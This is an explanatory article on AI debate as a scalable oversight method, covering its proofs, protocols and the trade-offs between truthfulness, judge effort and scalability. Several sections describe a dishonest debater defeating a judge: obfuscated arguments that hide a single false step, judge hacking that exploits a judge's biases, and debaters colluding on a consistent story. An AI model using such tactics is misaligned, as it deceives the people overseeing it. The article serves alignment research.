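# Conflicts between truthfulness, judge comprehension and scalability in AI debate

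## How an AI debate works and what is wanted from it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check without help. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge weaker than either of them decides which one wins. Developers can use the verdict as a training reward or to decide whether to accept an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later theory and experiments start from their version.

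Companies already have people compare AI systems' outputs, then train the systems to produce more of what those people rated highly. This depends on raters who can tell a good output from one that only looks good. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the difficulty to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect work. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of giving accurate feedback to a system that outperforms its supervisor.

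Debate is meant to help a judge evaluate an answer that the judge cannot check directly. Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. A novice who sees one move by a champion-level program cannot tell whether it is good. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two copies play until the game ends, the novice can count the points. Whether the first move was good depends on the whole tree of possible continuations. Nobody could read that tree, but a single game between strong players is evidence about it. A debate should work in the same way, by following one line of argument through a tree too large to show anyone. This depends on a claim that their 2018 paper states and treats as an empirical matter: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

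Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. In many later versions of debate, the debaters have unequal roles. A proposer gives and defends an answer, and a critic attacks it (papers often name them Alice and Bob). A debate protocol is the full set of rules, covering who speaks when, what the judge sees, and how the verdict determines each debater's reward.

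### A debate about prime numbers

The 2018 paper uses counting primes as an example. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are up to 100, and the proposer says 26 when the right answer is 25. The judge could test all hundred numbers, but the protocol avoids this by having the proposer split the range in two and give a count for each part. The critic names the part with the false count, the proposer splits that part, and so on.

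| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's counts for the two parts | Part the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 1–50: 15; 51–100: 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 51–75: 6; 76–100: 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 76–88: 2; 89–100: 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 89–94: 2; 95–100: 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 89–91: 2; 92–94: 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 89–90: 1; 91: 1 | 91 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then tests whether 91 is prime. It equals 7 times 13, so the proposer loses. The judge has done six small sums and one factorisation, and doubling the range to 200 would add only one more round.

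The proposer could choose where to put the error, but at least one of the two counts had to be false, because two true counts would have added up to the true total. If the proposer had said 25 and counted honestly, the critic would have had to dispute a true count in every round, and the last number would have supported the proposer. So 25 is the only answer that wins against a competent critic.

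The same dispute can also be run as cross-examination. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one debater writes down every intermediate step of a computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Here the proposer would write out a hundred lines, the critic would point to line 91, and the judge would have very little to read.

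Counting primes is an easy case for debate because the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole (a *decomposition*), the proposer has to commit to exact numbers, the critic knows which part is false, and the judge can do the final test. Everyday questions are less structured. In another of the 2018 examples, the debaters discuss where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's mind, so the debate has to continue until neither side can change it again.

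### Training and checking

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. Two copies of the model debate many questions, the verdicts serve as rewards, and the model gradually changes to win more often. After training, the debates can stop. A user asks a question and gets the model's opening answer, with no opponent or judge. If the argument above is right, that answer will tend to be true, because true answers won the training debates.

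One can also hold a debate over a particular answer and act on the verdict, without any training. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish this use from training, and the difference affects what counts as a good judge. Someone checking a single answer needs the verdict on that answer to be right. In training, a judge can be wrong fairly often without much damage, provided the mistakes are random. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over many debates and worry only about systematic ones, which a debater can learn to trigger. Their scheme also combines the two uses, since debates continue after deployment and developers keep retraining the model on the verdicts.

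The word "debate" also has a third use, which refers to a different subject. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some work on "multi-agent debate" has several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. This method has no weaker judge, so it avoids the problems of having one.

Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that it resembles a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats it as a stand-in for training on human ratings. In the usual form, the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline because,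 as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe, on half the questions the judge hears only the wrong side, whereas in debate the judge always hears both. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore also uses open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

### The properties wanted

A debate protocol is truthful if the best way to win is to give and defend the correct answer. This is a property of the protocol's incentives, so it can hold however a particular model behaves. Theorists divide it into two conditions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires completeness, which means an honest proposer can always win when the claim is true, and soundness, which means an honest critic can win with overwhelming probability when the claim is false. For experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a score.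 An agent argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer probability *p*. In a separate run, the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer probability *q*. The score is log *p* − log *q*, which is about 0.29 when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6. Because the two probabilities come from separate runs, they need not sum to one, so a judge can tend to believe whichever answer it hears defended and still give the true one a slightly higher probability.

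Judge comprehension is the judge's ability to follow the arguments well enough to decide on their merits. This may demand less of the judge than it seems to. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debate narrows to one inference in category theory. The debaters agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and it should, because a flaw could be hidden in a sentence that only looks logical, and a judge who can follow any three statements in a row may still lose track of an argument with a hundred.

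A 2018 theorem shows that a debate protocol can cover a very wide range of questions if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, some true answers may have no step-by-step defence. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, which a person or a model might acquire from thousands of cases without being able to reconstruct it as an argument. For questions that are out of reach, Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to win by admitting ignorance, but only if they can defend the admission, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody knows the answer.

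Judge effort is the amount of work a protocol requires of the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it by how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect, because human time is usually among the most expensive resources. Barnes and colleagues set a simpler target of at most ten minutes per debate, with the right verdict more than 90 percent of the time. Human work also grows with the number of debates. To limit this, the 2018 paper proposes training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people judge only a small share of the debates.

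The debaters' computation matters because a winning honest strategy is useless if it takes more computation than they have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines success as requiring that the debater on the correct side have the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is restricted. In the primes example, a critic might have read that the total is 25 but be unable to count any part of the range. It would know that 26 is wrong but have to guess between two parts six times to locate the error, with one chance in 64 of ending up at 91. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it is long and false and neither debater can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation. Such an argument wins under rules that treat an unrefuted argument as sound.

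Resistance to judge hacking is different from comprehension, though the two are easy to confuse. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A judge might understand nearly every debate and still have one bad habit, such as favoring longer answers. A debater that never trained with this judge would benefit from the habit only by accident, but one trained against the judge will tend to learn to exploit it. Irving and colleagues (2018) recognized the general worry that training a system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but found that this made things worse because, without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on a consistent story. They therefore kept the debate competitive and rely on each debater to expose the other.

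The last requirement is that the protocol be easy to train. Even if a protocol's best strategy is honest, there may be no practical training method that finds it and keeps it. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could lose an honest strategy. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies to refute, forget how to refute them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a proposer much stronger than its critic can give false answers that the critic cannot refute. Using the same model for both roles partly solves this, though speaking first or last can still be an advantage.

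Scalability, a term used constantly in papers on debate, combines several of these properties. It concerns how far a protocol extends to harder questions and stronger debaters without requiring too much judge effort or computation. Papers stress different parts of this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) stresses range and judge effort, aiming to solve a broad class of problems with few queries to human judgement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) treat a method as scalable if it continues to prevent exploitation of the judge as models grow more capable. A protocol can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. With cross-examination, for example, the judge reads very little however long the computation is, but the proposer's transcript grows with every step.

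### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Research on AI debate often uses two measurements that should not be confused. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, and answer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right, whatever the judge says.

A less accurate judge can be more useful for training. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge that accepts every answer is correct 80 times, but it rewards wrong answers as much as right ones, so training can't push the proposer towards right answers. A second judge rejects all 20 wrong answers but, because the critic persuades it too easily, also rejects half of the right ones. It is correct only 60 times, but training still pushes the proposer towards right answers, because they win half the time and wrong answers never win.

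Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. Since language models already answer many questions correctly, OpenTrust would score well on judge accuracy while providing no oversight. Partly for this reason, Elasky and colleagues score their judges with a measure that gives less credit for always returning the same verdict.

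A judge can also become better at spotting wrong answers while the proposer keeps producing as many as before. In experiments where researchers assign each debater a side, the debaters don't choose their answers, so the accuracy of those answers can't improve. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this as a gap in the evidence of its time, because experiments had shown more accurate supervisors but not the more accurate trained models that people want. Judge accuracy matters more when people use debate to check answers, while answer accuracy matters more when they use debate only to train a model and then rely on its answers without debate.

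### Three sorts of conflict

The properties above can pull against each other, and for different reasons.

Sometimes a proof shows that two of these goals are incompatible under stated assumptions. For example, Li and colleagues consider protocols that can ask for human judgment on individual questions but cannot examine how that judgment is reached. They prove that under such protocols, the work needed to check an argument must increase with its fragility, meaning how easily a few wrong sub-claims could overturn it.

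Two goals can also conflict because the judge's attention is limited. Holding every debate twice, with each debater going first once, removes any advantage from speaking order, but Irving and colleagues note that the judge then has twice as much to absorb.

A failure can also be specific to one debate design. For example, Kenton and colleagues limit the length of critiques so that the critic cannot win just by being verbose, but the limit also restricts what an honest critic can explain. Another way of balancing the game might avoid this.

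The remedies differ accordingly. More money or more patient judges will ease a shortage, but a proved incompatibility can be avoided only by giving up one of the proof's assumptions. A design failure calls for new rules, and an experiment that finds one is evidence about that protocol, but perhaps not much evidence about debate in general. It is not always obvious which kind of problem is present. A judge who can't follow a long debate may simply need more time to read the argument. But the rules may instead let a dishonest debater ignore awkward questions and change the subject, in which case extra time might only give the judge more evasions to read. Such a debate fails what Barnes and colleagues call a key requirement, that the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of the other's argument and have the verdict depend on it.

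## What the proofs guarantee and what they give up

Proofs about debate fix a protocol, make assumptions about the judge and the debaters' computing power, and show that honest play wins on a certain class of questions. The first proof, in 2018, covered a very large class but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Later proofs assume more realistic debaters, but they cover fewer questions or guarantee less about each one.

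### Unlimited debaters

To prove anything about the judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time. On a question *n* symbols long, it may take *n*² or *n*³ steps, for example, but not 2ⁿ. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If a debater supplies a solution and the program only has to check it, the class becomes NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Letting an opponent attack the solution raises the class by a level, and so does each further reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

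The limit on memory matters because it keeps each state of a simulation short enough for the debaters to show the judge. Suppose they disagree about the state after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which are too many to write out. They can repeatedly halve the run, as with the range of primes in the earlier example, with the proposer giving the state at the midpoint each time. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. The method works only for deterministic simulations, in which each state fixes the next.

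Debate shifts all the difficulty from the judge to the debaters. When a debate counts the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ by repeatedly halving the range, the judge does about 200 small sums and checks whether one number is prime. An honest debater would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or about 10³⁰, to produce the count with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. They call their complexity results analogies and do not expect trainable models to handle all of PSPACE.

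A classic result from 1992 shows that a single untrusted program can convince a polynomial-time checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. That result requires a mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment, which can only be consulted as a black box, by asking people. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that theorists added a second debater because the debate theorem still holds when a computation consults a black box, while the single-prover theorem does not. Chen, Kalai and Xi are uneasy about this solution because it assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough when the final answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the black box's replies were wrong, because the judge can then check a few replies at random.

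### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 theorem fails when the debaters have limited computing power, and the failure favors the dishonest side. According to Li and colleagues, Beth Barnes pointed this out in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. The proposer insists that it is, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but to identify which one, it would have to factor the number, a task so hard that a widely used encryption system relies on its difficulty.

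A dishonest debater does not need a famous hard problem to do this. Suppose the false claim is that a bridge design is safe. The proposer picks a statement that neither debater can settle, say that the rock under the north pier is granite, and offers two supporting claims:

1. If the rock is granite, the design is safe.
2. If claim 1 is true, the design is safe.

Together these claims imply that the design is safe, so the reasoning is valid. In formal logic, an if-then claim counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the rock is granite, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true. If it is some other rock, the reverse holds. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which. The proposer can now split each claim in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. A false claim always splits into one true and one false claim, and a true claim splits into two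 true ones. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

In a debate over this argument, the critic can only guess which half to dispute. After ten guesses, it has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false claim. Otherwise the judge examines a true claim and rules for the proposer. The judge would need about 3,070 such debates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the false claim at least once. That is about three times as many checks as reading every claim would take.

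Now suppose that the design really is safe and the proposer has an honest argument made of 1,024 true claims. A dishonest critic says that each claim is very probably right but at least one is wrong, and that it can't say which. To the judge this looks just like the other debate, because the critic says the same thing in both and the claim that the judge checks turns out to be fine. Accepting the complaint would let critics defeat every long true argument, but requiring the critic to find the error would let obfuscated arguments win.

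Sometimes the critic can explain why it cannot find the error. In the factoring case, it might persuade the judge that testing a number is easy but finding its factors is hard, so its failure to name the right interval proves nothing. This works only if the judge can follow an argument about where the difficulty lies. An expert who distrusts a derivation because similar ones have gone wrong before may have no such argument. Barnes's team encountered this problem in debates between people about physics, where the arguments did not look obviously suspicious, and *Avoiding Obfuscation* treats this as a sign that training could drift toward obfuscation in some settings.

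Two kinds of argument remain safe to accept. One is short enough for the critic to search completely. The other is redundant enough that a false conclusion would require many false steps, so even a random check has a good chance of finding one. The next two protocols each rely on one of these kinds.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on complete searches. Its cross-examination lets the critic read the whole written argument before naming the one step that the judge will check. If the argument has *T* steps, an honest debater needs time on the order of *T* log *T*, not much more than solving the problem takes. The amount of human judgment stays fixed however large *T* becomes. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the critic can find any false step in the written argument. The proposer in the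 factoring example could not make its argument under these rules, because it would have to write out a test of every possible factor.

The proofs apply only to questions for which the debaters can write out a complete argument that people could, with enough patience, check line by line. A model might reach a correct answer through reasoning that can't be written out this way, and the paper leaves open whether another protocol could cover those cases while keeping honest play efficient. It also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge each step.

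In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. In the main theorem, each question instead has some probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the theorem applies only to computations that are *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgment's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. With *K* = 2, for example, changing the judgments' probabilities by at most one percentage point changes the final probability by less than two points.

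A population's average answer is stable in this sense, because a few changed replies hardly affect it. An unstable example is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, since a single changed reply reverses the result. In the worst case, *K* is about as large as the number of steps.

In this version, the proposer states how likely a person is to say yes at each step that needs judgment. The two debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to turn the probability into a definite yes or no. The critic can stop the debate at any step and challenge the stated probability. In the paper's example, the proposer reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and states that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If the critic objects, human raters examine only that study. The proposer wins if the share who find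 a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

The paper specifies how accurate the proposer's probability must be and how many judgments to collect to check it. Let *d* be 150*K*, rounded up. The judge takes *r* = 192 × *d*² × log 100 samples and rejects the proposer's probability if it is off by 1/(4*d*) or more. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and with the natural logarithm *r* is about 19.9 million human judgments on a single step. The count grows with the square of *K*, to about 80 million for *K* = 2 and 2 billion for *K* = 10. It is high even for *K* = 1 because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point, in the share of people who would say yes.

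These figures are unsuitable for planning because proofs often use larger constants than necessary. When in doubt, the paper recommends relying on the constants in its computer-checked version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. That version is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. It confirms that the protocol is correct and counts the queries to human judgment, but it doesn't cover memory use.

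The theorem's growth with *K*² limits how much human work the protocol can save. People could carry out all *T* steps themselves, so debate saves human judgment only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. With the printed constants and *K* = 1, the saving would begin at around 20 million steps. The theorem also guarantees the honest side only a 60 percent chance of winning each debate. A majority verdict from 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98 percent, but the judge might have to collect the samples up to 101 times.

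### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* relies on redundancy instead. It goes back to splitting claims into parts, so nobody has to write out the full argument, and it gives the critic a different job. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the false part. It only says how likely each part is to be true, and the proposer has to show where those probabilities are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

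1. The proposer answers the question. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes, and the proposer earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. It can say, for example, that exactly one is false.
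4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance gives the resulting verdict on the larger claim. The proposer gains if this verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The proposer picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

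Suppose the proposer has split a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. An honest estimator gives the claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim 90 percent, and adds that exactly one sub-claim is false. These numbers are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing from step 4. It picks a sub-claim and says that 90 percent is too low, and the judge checks. The proposer gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can therefore say that one of the sub-claims is false without having to find out which.

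Now suppose all ten sub-claims are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers. An honest proposer that knows the sub-claims are true gains 0.1 every time. The estimator loses only a little by lying, because it has spread one large falsehood over ten small errors. If the proposer splits again before the judge checks anything, the estimator's error falls to 0.01, and after a third split to 0.001.

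The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors stay small. A split is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε* whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. If a conclusion requires ten true sub-claims to all hold, *ρ* = 10, because the ten chances of error can add up. *ρ* is smaller if, for example, a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so the chance of a reversal is at most four times the chance of error in each study, and *ρ* = 4.

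The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round to make up for the shrinking errors. This is enough for stable arguments but not for more fragile ones. Suppose *ρ* is 4 and an honest proposer splits a true claim twice into ten parts that must all hold. A truthful estimator would leave the proposer with a reward of 1/64. An estimator that denies the claim and spreads the falsehood evenly would leave the proposer with only 1/100, so the estimator does better by lying.

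*Avoiding Obfuscation* acknowledges that the protocol rejects all unstable arguments, true or false, because it can't distinguish between them. An honest proposer with only a fragile argument will lose. A dishonest proposer gains nothing from making its argument fragile, so the paper describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Even so, the puzzle of the two 1,024-claim arguments remains unsolved. The protocol also handles mathematical proofs poorly, since a single bad step can ruin one, and the paper suggests having a computer check them separately.

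Stable arguments also reduce the number of debates needed for training. If debaters split claims five times into ten parts and choose at random where to look, they need on the order of 100,000 debates before the critic catches a flaw. With *ρ* = 4, a useful training signal should appear after about 1,000. But the estimator must track every combination of true and false sub-claims, and the bound on its computation contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 128 for two sub-claims and more than 10 billion for ten, so in practice each claim could be split into only a few sub-claims at a time.

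An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the definition above is the corrected one.

### Why the newer guarantee is weaker

The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that for every dishonest proposer, some estimator of limited size keeps the proposer's reward low. A different proposer may require a different estimator, and the proof does not provide one that works against them all. This gives the estimator an advantage like that of a rock, paper, scissors player who sees the opponent's move first and can always win, even though no single move beats all the others.

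Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, picks the best response. In equilibrium, the leader's strategy gets the highest reward possible given how the follower will respond. In prover-estimator debate, the prover leads, and answering truthfully gets the highest reward because some estimator would penalize lies.

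In the earlier protocols honesty is a dominant strategy, so the honest debater can follow the same prescribed rules against any opponent. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable and tractable. Without a dominant strategy, an estimator fitted to an earlier version of the proposer may do badly against the current one, so training has to keep the estimator up to date. *Avoiding Obfuscation* recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the proposer.

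The newer guarantee is also an average over questions. Under the theorem's assumptions, a proposer at equilibrium correctly answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions drawn from the training distribution, where *ε* measures how closely those assumptions hold. If *ε* is 1 percent, that means more than 95 percent. The theorem doesn't restrict which questions the remaining answers come from, so they could all concern the same dangerous subject. A worst-case guarantee covers each question separately. The difference matters most to someone who wants to use a debate to check one particular answer, because the reward in a single prover-estimator debate is only loosely tied to whether the answer is right.

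| | Recursive debate (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | All of PSPACE | Those with a complete argument short enough to write out | Those with a stable argument whose parts the proposer can answer |
| Computing power for honest play | Unlimited | Slightly more than solving the problem takes | For the estimator, a bounded multiple of the proposer's |
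| Human judgment per debate | One final check | A fixed amount, growing with *K*² when people disagree | The last round only |
| What the guarantee covers | Every question | Every question | Most questions in the training distribution |
| Opponents that honest play beats | All | All, with at least 60 percent probability when people disagree | For the estimator, the proposer it was built to answer |

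Li and colleagues' own 2026 protocol, based on fractional block sensitivity, restores the stronger guarantee for the same class of stable arguments.

### Winning strategies still have to be found

The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build one. The procedure starts with uninformative probabilities and corrects them whenever the proposer can tell them apart from the truth. Nobody can run it, because each correction requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof does not show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. Guan and Hou have since tried training language models on the protocol in *When Debate Fails*.

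The other proofs have the same gap. A winning strategy may exist for exactly the right answers, but the debaters may be unable to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which earlier work on learning had not addressed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied efficient ways to play repeated games with very large numbers of moves, including debates, but Lechner and colleagues point out that the debaters in that model never have to learn how the judge decides. In their own model, the debaters start without knowing how the judge decides, see a verdict after each debate, and never learn the correct answer.

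In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer has two possible arguments. If it uses the decisive one, the judge answers correctly whatever the critic says. If it uses the weak one, the judge agrees with the critic. The proposer does not know which argument is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them until it loses, then tries another pair.

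If the critic aims to minimize its losses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, even always agreeing with the proposer. This is because a proposer with the right answer and the decisive argument will beat the critic every time, so the critic's worst case is always to lose every round. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that happens to start with the wrong answer and the weak argument wins the first round and never changes its answer. This happens one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. The proposer still looks successful, because its expected total is at most 1.5 losses. If the critic always objects instead, the proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before it settles on the right one.

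Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging the critic by its regret, which counts only the rounds it could have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. The agreeable critic is partly a product of worst-case analysis, since a critic rewarded for each win would soon learn to object. But the example shows that a proposer can have an excellent debate record and still be wrong every time.

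In another constructed case, even debaters that each minimize their worst-case regret can give wrong answers half the time, while two debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of getting the answer right, and a developer who could give models that goal would have much less need for debate.

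Judge errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Suppose that the best cooperating debaters would make up to *m* mistakes with a perfect judge, and that the judge then gives *k* wrong verdicts. For some families of questions, the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to *k* times *m*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. In one of Lechner and colleagues' constructions, the debaters average at least 1.5 wrong answers for each wrong verdict even though the wrong verdicts are random, a kind of error that Buhl and colleagues expect to average out. The winning arguments in that construction follow no pattern from one question to the next, so experience helps very little. Real models do generalize between questions, and random errors may harm them less, but the proofs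 do not establish how much less.

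## Why fragile arguments are costly to check

Random checks rarely expose a false conclusion when a single false step is enough to support it. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a debate protocol that relies on random checks and proved how the work it requires grows with an argument's fragility. They also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. This is the clearest proved conflict in the theory of debate because it quantifies the extra work needed to accept fragile arguments.

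### Checking by sampling

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI system that does social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The debaters agree in advance to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. The debate runs as follows:

1. The proposer splits the claim into sub-claims, one for each paper, and says which are true. If these answers don't imply its answer to the main claim, it loses.
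2. The critic calculates how easily wrong answers could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is more fragile than a limit set in advance, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The proposer splits that sub-claim, and the process repeats.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge answers the question that remains. The proposer wins if it gave the same answer.

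Suppose the proposer says that 66 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. A critic that picks one answer at random has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer is enough to make the conclusion false, and the critic's chance of picking it may be as low as one in 50.

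In this protocol, the critic only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not which answer is wrong. The 2018 protocol required the critic to know which answer was wrong, which is why obfuscated arguments could defeat it. In this protocol, the critic's probabilities depend on the agreed rule and the proposer's stated answers, so it can use the same procedure against every opponent and on every question. Prover-estimator debate has no such procedure.

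### How ρ measures fragility

The measure of fragility is *fractional block sensitivity*, or *ρ*. Suppose a dishonest proposer chooses at random which answers to falsify. It always falsifies enough to reverse the conclusion, but it keeps the highest chance of any one answer being false as low as possible. If that chance is a quarter, *ρ* is 4, and if it is one in 50, *ρ* is 50. *ρ* is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate.

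The formal definition uses a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Call a set of answers *B* a sensitive block if reversing all of them reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight *w*(*B*) of at least zero. Then

*ρ* = the maximum of Σ *w*(*B*), provided that for each sub-claim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1.

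Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same solution value. In this case, the dual puts a weight *t*(*i*) of at least zero on each sub-claim *i*:

*ρ* = the minimum of Σ *t*(*i*), provided that the sub-claims in each sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

The critic solves the dual to get a weight *t*(*i*) for each sub-claim *i*, then picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the total weight. If the proposer says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of those 66 gets a weight of 1/17, because any block that reverses the majority must include at least 17 of them. *ρ* is then 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, each gets a weight of 1, and *ρ* is 50. If the rule requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, *ρ* is 99.

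So *ρ* depends on both the rule and the answers. If all 99 papers support the claim, *ρ* is just under 2 when the rule requires a majority, but 99 when it requires every paper. *ρ* also depends on which side the proposer is on. If the proposer argues that not all 99 sub-claims are true, it can mark one as false and the critic checks that one, so *ρ* is 1. A long chain of reasoning takes much more work to confirm than to refute once somebody has found the false step.

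The calculation itself can be hard. Ninety-nine answers can form 2⁹⁹ possible blocks, far too many to list. Majority voting counts every supporting paper equally, so the critic can use a shortcut, but an irregular rule might not allow one.

### What five levels cost

Suppose the proposer's answer to the main claim is wrong. Some of its answers to the sub-claims must also be wrong, because correct ones would have given the correct conclusion. Correcting the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most *ρ*, so the critic picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The proposer must then defend that answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, the judge catches the proposer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

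An honest proposer with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. The table shows how much work five levels require, assuming every level has the same structure and the liar makes as few errors as possible.

| Argument at each level | *ρ* | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
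| 66 of 99 true, majority required | About 4 | 1 in 1,024 | About 3,070 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority required | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million | About 940 million |
| 99 of 99 true, all required | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion | About 28 billion |

The whole argument contains 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final questions. With *ρ* = 4, sampling reduces this to a few thousand. But when every sub-claim must be true, sampling takes more work than reading everything.

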